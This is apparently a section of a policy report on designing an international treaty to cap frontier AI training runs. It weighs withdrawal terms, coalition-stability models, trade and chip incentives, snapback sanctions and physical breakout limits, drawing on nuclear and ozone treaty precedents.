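The argument for acting first is stronger if superintelligence would be as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, because nobody could defend themselves once it existed. But a government would have to accept that premise before it accepted the legal conclusion, and a state that left the agreement would probably have rejected the premise.

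The precedents in the draft show that states sometimes use force or sanctions, but not that a treaty can authorise force. They include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The closest precedent for action against a former member is the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test. The Council imposed them under the UN Charter, not under the treaty North Korea had left. It could do the same to a small country that left an AI agreement, but the United States and China could each veto a resolution against themselves.

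The clause could still have some legal effect among the remaining members. They would promise not to retaliate against a member that took protective action, provided it published its targets and reasons and stopped once the threat was gone. They could also cut off trade in chips, which usually doesn't need Security Council permission. A public warning might also deter a government, even if acting on the warning would be illegal.

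#### Would a state that wants to leave disarm first?

A government that left the agreement to train larger models would defeat its purpose by giving up its chips. Few US presidents would obey Article XV to regain the right to build AI computing capacity, because the United States would have to dismantle or hand over most of the world's existing capacity, including the chips that run services its people and businesses already use.

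The terms would be easier to accept for a country that had few chips and left for another reason, such as the cost of inspections or the restrictions on research. But inspectors could not be sure it had handed over everything. *Is a pause enforceable?* estimates that outsiders could probably detect undeclared capacity down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was actively concealing it. A cluster of that size could complete a run of 10^24 operations in a little over two days.

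Article XV would thus mainly discourage lawful exits. This may be what its drafters want, because they fear that one country's departure would lead others to leave. But a powerful government determined to leave would have more reason to ignore the notice period or cheat in secret, and the remaining members would then have at most the 19 days of warning in the timeline.

Scher and colleagues write that their terms go beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses and that sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme, and they do not claim to have solved the problem. One of the drafters, answering a reader online, expressed little confidence in the particular terms and expected governments to negotiate them heavily. The drafter also argued that leaving would look unattractive anyway, because the members would control the supply of chips. That may be true for most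 countries, but the argument is weaker for the United States and China, because they would control the supply themselves.

The draft mentions stronger methods, such as letting each power shut down the other's chips remotely, but does not adopt them.

### Ending the limit without anyone leaving

A government may be less inclined to leave if it knows when or how the limit will end. Finke distinguishes a termination condition, which ends the agreement, from a relaxation condition, which raises the limit. The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a multi-year record of solving AI safety problems and there were strong controls on misuse. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

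#### The incentive to prepare for the end date

A fixed end date is easy to verify and familiar from other treaties, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. Finke also warns that developers who expect the agreement to end will spend its last years preparing. They could buy chips, collect data and design the models they intend to train on the first day after it ends.

If the performance of the leading AI supercomputers kept doubling every nine months, as it did before 2025, it would grow about 100-fold in five years, or about 650-fold with a two-year extension. When the agreement expired, everyone would become free to train at once, with far more capacity than when it began. A government that planned to race could avoid the trouble of withdrawing by waiting for the agreement to expire.

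Finke suggests that the agreement might have to restrict these preparations too, which would make it harder to enforce. Raising the limit in steps would reduce the incentive to prepare, because the limit would not end all at once. It would also let inspectors study the models trained at each step before governments agreed to the next.

#### Conditions in place of a date

Each condition that Finke considers could fail in its own way.

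| Condition for raising the limit | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| A council of experts judges the risk low enough | Governments may weigh unemployment, misuse and extinction differently from the experts |
| An AI system withstands attempts to misuse it | Other attackers may succeed after the official testers have failed |
| AI causes few harmful incidents | Somebody could cause incidents to keep the limit in place, and a quiet year with weak models says little about stronger ones |
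| Countries set up a joint AI project | A state whose participation is required could keep the limit in force by staying out |

Finke gives an example of the second problem. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers, and none of them got it to do so for all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If governments had raised a training limit because of the first result, they would have had to lower it again within a week.

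Companies would work hard to satisfy whatever condition the agreement set. This would be useful if it led them to spend more on safety research, but they might find a way to meet the condition without making their systems safer.

Because no condition is reliable yet, Finke would impose the limit first and leave the conditions to the new organisation. Governments also acted in stages to protect the ozone layer, but they postponed the limits, agreeing on a general convention in 1985 and on binding limits in 1987.

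#### Who can stop the limit from continuing?

Under Finke's plan, the agreement ends unless the parties agree on the conditions or extend it. A state that wanted to escape the limit could therefore refuse every proposal and wait five years. It would not need an extraordinary event or have to give notice. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of members could be enough, but a group without the United States or China could not maintain the limit in practice.

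Under the MIRI draft, the limit continues until the Executive Council changes it. A state that wanted to keep the limit could block attempts to relax it, and a state that wanted to end it would have to persuade the Council or leave the agreement.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for further fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. No single state could end the treaty by refusing to extend it, although each kept its right to withdraw.

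## Designs meant to make refusal and exit less likely

No court can make a state join a treaty or stay in it, so negotiators have to make membership worth more to each government than staying out. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) worked out how many states will stay in an agreement out of self-interest when outsiders benefit from the members' restraint without sharing it. The number is often small, which is why some treaties also reward members and penalize non-members.

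### Barrett's model of a self-enforcing agreement

Suppose that ten identical states are deciding whether to limit AI training. Complying takes 3.5 from a state's payoff but makes the world safer, which adds 1 to every state's payoff, including its own. These numbers are invented to fit Barrett's formulas. A state's own compliance leaves it 2.5 worse off, so without an agreement no state complies, although each would gain 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 if all of them did.

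The members of an agreement decide together whether to comply. If k of them do, each member gets a payoff of k − 3.5 and each outsider gets k.

| Members that comply | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | (no outsiders) |

A group of three would lose by complying, so its members would not comply. Four is the smallest group that gains. None of the four would leave, because the other three would then stop complying and the leaver would get nothing instead of 0.5. A fifth member would leave, because the other four would keep complying and it would get 4 as an outsider instead of 1.5. The agreement therefore settles at four members, who gain 2 in total while the six outsiders gain 24. The combined gain is 26 out of a possible 65.

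If complying costs a state c and gives every state a benefit of d, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than c/d. With ten states, c = 9.5 and d = 1, all ten would join, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett concludes that nearly full participation is possible mainly when there is little to gain from it.

The result is the same when members deal with each other repeatedly. Members could threaten to stop complying whenever one of them cheats, but the threat works only if they would be willing to carry it out. Suppose one of the four cheats and then makes amends by complying alone for a period. The other three get 1 each while they punish it and would get only 0.5 each by forgiving it at once, so they punish it. With five members, the others would get 1.5 each by forgiving at once and only 1 by punishing, so they would not carry out the threat.

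In this model, the worst a cheating member can do is act as though it had left. A threat strong enough to keep states from leaving is therefore also strong enough to make them comply, and Barrett argues that the hard part is getting states to join. But the model assumes that everyone can see who is complying. A government that trained a large AI model in secret would not provoke the response meant to deter it.

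#### Could the agreement insist on all ten?

Negotiators could make the agreement binding only once all ten states have ratified it. Each state would then choose between a payoff of 6.5 and nothing. But if one refused, the other nine could still get 5.5 each by going ahead, so they would be tempted to drop the condition, much as eleven countries did when they revived the Trans-Pacific Partnership. Barrett points out that most treaties attract more parties than their minimum. He suggests that the minimum usually helps states coordinate but does little to deter free-riding.

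#### What if two states matter far more than the rest?

Suppose that two of the ten states hold nearly all the computing capacity, so the other eight's choices can be ignored. Each large state that complies gives up 5 and provides a benefit of 4 to every state, including itself. If only one complies, it loses 1 overall, but if both comply, each gains 3. Either can therefore stop the agreement by refusing.

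The eight smaller states would gain 64 between them without limiting anything, so a large state could ask them to pay for its consent. If compliance cost each large state 5, a threat to refuse would be partly a bluff, because the state making it would give up a gain of 3. If compliance cost 9, both large states would lose by complying and would need the payment. Other governments would have trouble telling these cases apart, because only the large state knows its own compliance cost.

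Differences between countries do not generally make cooperation easier. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) studied a model of emissions with two types of country, one more sensitive to pollution than the other. They found that stable coalitions, when they existed, were very small and no larger than those among identical countries. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* finds that coalitions can be much larger when countries trade, though larger coalitions do not necessarily cut emissions much further.

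These models probably understate the temptation to refuse a training limit. In the ten-state example, a state saves 2.5 by not complying, whatever the others do. In a race for AI, a state that kept training would also gain a lead, which would be worth more if more of its rivals had stopped.

### Trade limits and money: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive by restricting trade with countries that had not joined. The original *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required each party to ban imports of the controlled gases from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. From 1993, developing countries inside the treaty could not export the gases to non-members. The parties also had to list products containing the gases and ban imports of those products from non-members. UNEP's amended version extends the import ban to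 groups of chemicals that the parties added later.

In the ten-state example, a trade ban that left each outsider worse off by more than 2.5 would make joining the better choice however many other states had joined, so all ten would join. But the ban would have to do that much harm even while the agreement had few members, and those members would have to be willing to lose the trade too.

Developing countries needed more reason to join, because they were about to buy large numbers of refrigerators and the older chemicals were cheap. The Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties set up a Multilateral Fund to pay for the switch to substitutes. The Fund had $160 million for its first three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral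 Environmental Agreements*, conclude that the Fund played a key role in China's decision, along with the government's wish to appear responsible and its environmental agency's interest in gaining authority. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the Protocol.

*Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* finds that countries with more exposure to regional trade agreements ratified the Montreal Protocol's amendments faster, especially if those agreements had clauses on ozone-depleting chemicals. New agreements without such clauses increased the use of these chemicals relative to the Protocol's targets.

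It is doubtful that the Montreal Protocol's methods would work for frontier AI training, which is a harder problem. Barrett argues that the benefits of banning ozone-depleting chemicals were so large compared with the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country adopted one. The trade limits and the Multilateral Fund were needed to bring in poorer countries and stop factories from moving to non-members, not to persuade a great power to give up a leading industry. With AI, even a very worried government could not make its country safe from other countries' models by stopping only its own training.

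#### Chips for members only

The closest AI equivalent would be to sell advanced chips only to members. Scher and colleagues propose export controls and sanctions for non-members, and suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

This would put pressure on a country like Brazil, which has no other source of advanced chips, but not on the United States. China makes far fewer chips than it wants, and Washington already restricts what it can buy. An American offer to lift those restrictions might therefore give China a strong incentive to ratify. The offer would lose value as Chinese factories improved, and refusing to sell gives China more reason to improve them. Every chip sold would also shorten the time China needed for a large training run if the agreement later collapsed.

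Members could also share the benefits of advanced AI itself. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals for an international laboratory that would be the only one allowed to train models using more than a set number of operations (10^23 in one proposal and 10^24 in another). Countries that refused to join would have no part in its work. This is attractive to small countries, which could never train such models themselves, but the United States would give up a lead in return for a share. The laboratory would also train models that the MIRI draft prohibits everywhere.

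### Snapback: penalties that return unless a vote stops them

If Iran broke the 2015 nuclear deal, Russia or China could veto new UN sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 therefore allowed the earlier sanctions to return without a vote to reimpose them. Any country in the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to perform its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, which any permanent member could veto. If the Council did not adopt one, all six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force.

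The United States lost the right to bring back the penalties when it left the deal in 2018. It tried to use this procedure in August 2020, but thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected that it was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action.

Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal. On 28 August 2025, less than two months before the procedure was due to expire, they notified the Council that Iran's uranium stocks were far above the deal's limits. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Russia, China and Iran all called the step invalid.

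The procedure overcame the veto, but it could not make Russia or China enforce the sanctions. It also restored all the sanctions at once, and Iran had said in the deal that it would treat this as grounds to stop performing its side. A government might hesitate to use a penalty that ends the agreement it is supposed to protect.

An AI agreement could apply snapback in smaller steps. For example, members might deliver chips in quarterly instalments, which would stop after a complaint unless the Executive Council voted to continue them. This could work against a country that imports its chips. Russia and China accepted snapback because it was aimed at Iran, but neither China nor the United States seems likely to accept it against itself. If they were the only two Council members, a complaint by either would be enough to keep the penalty on the other.

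### Provisional application: starting before ratification

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states may apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Unless they have agreed otherwise, a state can stop applying the treaty by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

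Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally when it joined in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a nerve gas attack near Damascus. It agreed to follow the terms immediately instead of waiting the 30 days until the Convention became binding, and inspectors were in Damascus by 1 October. The original members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade applied it provisionally for 47 years.

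For AI training, provisional application could remove the incentive to finish a very large run between signature and entry into force. Signatories could agree to observe the cap from the day they sign and to declare their large data centres at the same time.

The main objection to provisional application is that it binds a government before its legislature has approved the treaty. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally, but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former owners of the oil company Yukos for breaking the treaty's rules on investment. Russia argued that it could not have accepted those rules without a vote in parliament, and the Dutch courts finally rejected its challenge to the award in October 2025. Legislators who remember the case may be wary of letting a president sign a similar agreement.

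An American president would still need a statute to apply the cap to private companies, so it would be easier to start with declarations and with visits to data centres whose owners agree to them.

### Making exit harder at home

Some countries require the legislature's approval before the government can leave a treaty. American law now requires this for NATO. Courts have enforced such requirements elsewhere. South Africa's government gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. The following February, the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the government should have obtained parliament's approval first. The government revoked the notice in March, and the country is still a member.

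In Britain the same kind of ruling only delayed an exit. In January 2017 the Supreme Court held that ministers needed an act of Parliament before they could give notice of leaving the European Union. Parliament passed one in less than two months. Requiring legislative approval therefore helps most when the legislature wants to stay and the government does not.

It also depends on courts that can overrule the government. The United States could restrict its own president to some extent, but China's leaders would remain free to change their minds. American senators might reasonably ask why only the United States should give up flexibility. The restriction could still help the United States in the negotiation, because China has good reason to worry that the next president will withdraw.

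### Physical limits on breakout

Because a legal promise does not slow down a government that has decided to break it, some researchers have proposed measures that would physically slow a breakout or let other countries interrupt one.

| Measure | How it would work | How ready it is | How a government could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on chip production | Factories make only an agreed number of advanced chips | Feasible now for the few leading factories, if their governments agree | To freeze a rival's disadvantage |
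| Remote shut-off | Another country or a joint body can disable the chips | Not proven against a government that has the chips in its possession | To cripple a rival's economy in an unrelated dispute |
| Shared keys | Chips run only while every key-holder keeps renewing its permission | Has the same security problem, and needs a trusted way to issue the keys | To demand concessions before each renewal |
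| Chips held in third countries | A state owns or rents chips that stand on a neutral country's territory | Needs no new technology, but years of construction | The host can seize the chips or charge for access |

A cap on chip production would limit how fast a breakout could be. If capacity doubles every nine months, it grows sixteenfold in three years, and a run of 10^26 operations that takes 500,000 H100s about 4.7 days would take about seven hours. A cap that kept the number of chips constant would keep the time at 4.7 days. China would probably object that a freeze at today's numbers would lock in an American advantage of about seven to one.

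Remote shut-off has a partial precedent in the chip industry. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable the machines it had supplied to TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. Disabling chips inside a rival's data centre is much harder, because the rival's engineers could spend months studying the chips to find a way around the shut-off.

Shared keys resemble the Cold War controls on the American Thor nuclear missiles that Britain hosted between 1959 and 1963. A launch required a British and an American officer to each turn a key. But the two countries were allies and wanted to prevent a launch that either opposed. Under an AI agreement, the key-holders would be rivals, and the chips would be doing everyday work for hospitals and banks.

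Finke considers shared keys the more favourable case but does not assume that governments will have them. Without them, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke adds that a good reputation is worth more if countries with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, which is uncertain.

The nearest precedent for holding chips abroad is Iran's shipment of about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015. Iran could not use the material for a bomb while it was in Russia. Data centres in a neutral country would work in a similar way, since a government that wanted to break the limit would first have to overcome the host's control of the chips. But most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, and no neutral country has enough electricity to run a large share of them. The agreement would also depend on the host's participation.

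All these measures can be used for coercion as well as enforcement. A country that can switch off its rival's chips because of an illegal training run can also do so during a tariff dispute or just before a war. China is already suspicious, and in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in chips the company sold there. NVIDIA answered that its chips had no kill switch and should never have one.

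Negotiators could reduce the danger somewhat by putting keys only on large training clusters, so that withholding a key would not interrupt existing services, and by having permissions lapse slowly enough to leave time for talks. Two rivals that could each shut off the other might also hesitate to do it first. But this balance would fail if one secretly found a way around the lock, and neither could be sure the other had not.

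### Starting with cheaper commitments

Governments could build up to a full agreement in stages, as Scher and colleagues propose. The early stages require little of governments and let them learn about each other. If China gives accurate notice of its large training runs for two years, American officials will have better evidence about whether to trust its chip declarations. Inspectors would also gain experience before anything important depended on them.

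The United States and the Soviet Union took a small step of this kind in June 1963, when they agreed to set up a direct communications link. They signed the partial test ban less than two months later. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before, so the link probably had little to do with the test ban.

Barrett's model suggests why early stages are easier and why they may not lead much further. If a measure costs a state 0.8 and gives it a benefit of 1, the state gains even by acting alone, so all ten states would join. When the cost rises to 3.5, states again have a reason to stay out, and six of the ten would refuse the next stage.

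Political scientists have debated the same point using the record of real treaties. Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states mostly keep their promises without sanctions, which treaties rarely authorise and states rarely use. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is high because most treaties ask for little that states would not have done anyway. Barrett agrees partly with each side. He finds that even if every state keeps its promises, many will avoid making demanding ones.

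Delay is a more serious problem for AI agreements than it was for most earlier ones. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, with few firm obligations, and the Kyoto Protocol's emission limits did not take effect until 2005. To avoid such a delay, negotiators could put every stage in one treaty, so that legislatures ratify only once. Each new stage would begin when inspectors reported that the last one was working. A government could still withdraw just before the demanding stage began, but it would have to do so openly.

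### What has worked in other treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reports the broadest attempt so far to test whether treaties work as intended. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman writes that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records over ten years. They found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones.

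Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what they were meant to do. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security showed no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that studies associated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with lower rates of child labour, and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with higher ones.

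The team also compared enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, with procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency in treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement appeared to make treaties more effective. Treaties from smaller negotiating forums seemed to do better than those from large ones, possibly because negotiators in large forums weaken the terms to satisfy more governments. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from signature rather than from ratification or entry into force.

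If these results apply to AI, inspections alone would not be enough, and two powers negotiating with a few others would do better than a conference of 190 countries. But the review covered only treaties with more than two parties, so it left out the main American and Soviet arms agreements. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say the quality and range of the evidence must improve. And an average across hundreds of estimates can hide a success like the Montreal Protocol.

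The studies in the review are also subject to selection bias. Governments choose which treaties to join, and those that would have behaved well anyway may be the first to ratify, which makes a treaty look more effective than it is. Selection may also make a treaty look less effective than it is if the treaty takes on a very hard problem. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), part of an earlier debate, accepts that selection bias is real but argues that a treaty can attract willing governments and still change how they behave. Similarly, governments may accept sanctions only in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case adding sanctions to another treaty would not have the same effect.

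Oversight might also matter more for a training limit than the averages suggest. Tariffs are public, so a trading partner knows when to retaliate. But inspectors would have to find a secret training run before anyone could punish it, so penalties alone would be useless.

### Would anyone sign an agreement that is costly to leave?

Every measure that makes leaving harder also gives governments a reason not to join. A president who would sign a cap with a withdrawal clause might refuse one with shared keys and automatic penalties. Finke acknowledges this concern and adds that a state with too little freedom inside an agreement is more likely to violate it.

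Scher and colleagues admit that under their agreement the United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections might leak secrets, and companies and financial markets would suffer. They reply that governments do not accept even a small chance of catastrophe in other fields, such as nuclear power, and that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. Whether a government accepted the agreement would then depend on whether it believed the danger was this great, rather than on how severe the terms were. On this view, the obstacle is disagreement about the danger, and making exit easier would not remove it.

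Finke cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as support. Governments that feared nuclear war accepted international inspections that went beyond anything they had agreed to before. The treaty is weaker support than it seems, because it requires only countries without nuclear weapons to accept those inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their sites to open. The 1987 missile treaty is better evidence that great powers will admit inspectors, though either side could withdraw on six months' notice.

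Some statistical evidence also suggests that strict terms deter governments less than the objection assumes. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, examined more than 200 global environmental treaties. They expected monitoring and enforcement to deter countries, but found no significant effect on the number that ratified. Offers of assistance raised participation substantially and dispute settlement procedures also raised it, while specific obligations lowered it.

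The last of these findings is bad news for a training cap, because a limit of 10^24 operations is about as specific as an obligation can be. The encouraging finding about enforcement may not apply to AI. Bernauer and colleagues could study only finished treaties, and they acknowledge that the hardest problems may never produce one. Few environmental treaties expose members to anything as severe as losing control of their own computers. The study also counts every ratification equally, but an AI agreement could attract 150 countries and still fail because one did not join.

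The paper mentions a theoretical result by Michael Gilligan that might help: the trade-off between strict terms and wide membership arises when all members must adopt the same policy, and disappears if each can set its policy at a different level. A training agreement could ask smaller countries with few chips only to register those chips and help stop smuggling. Letting the United States and China adopt different limits would be much harder, because the country with the higher limit would pull ahead.
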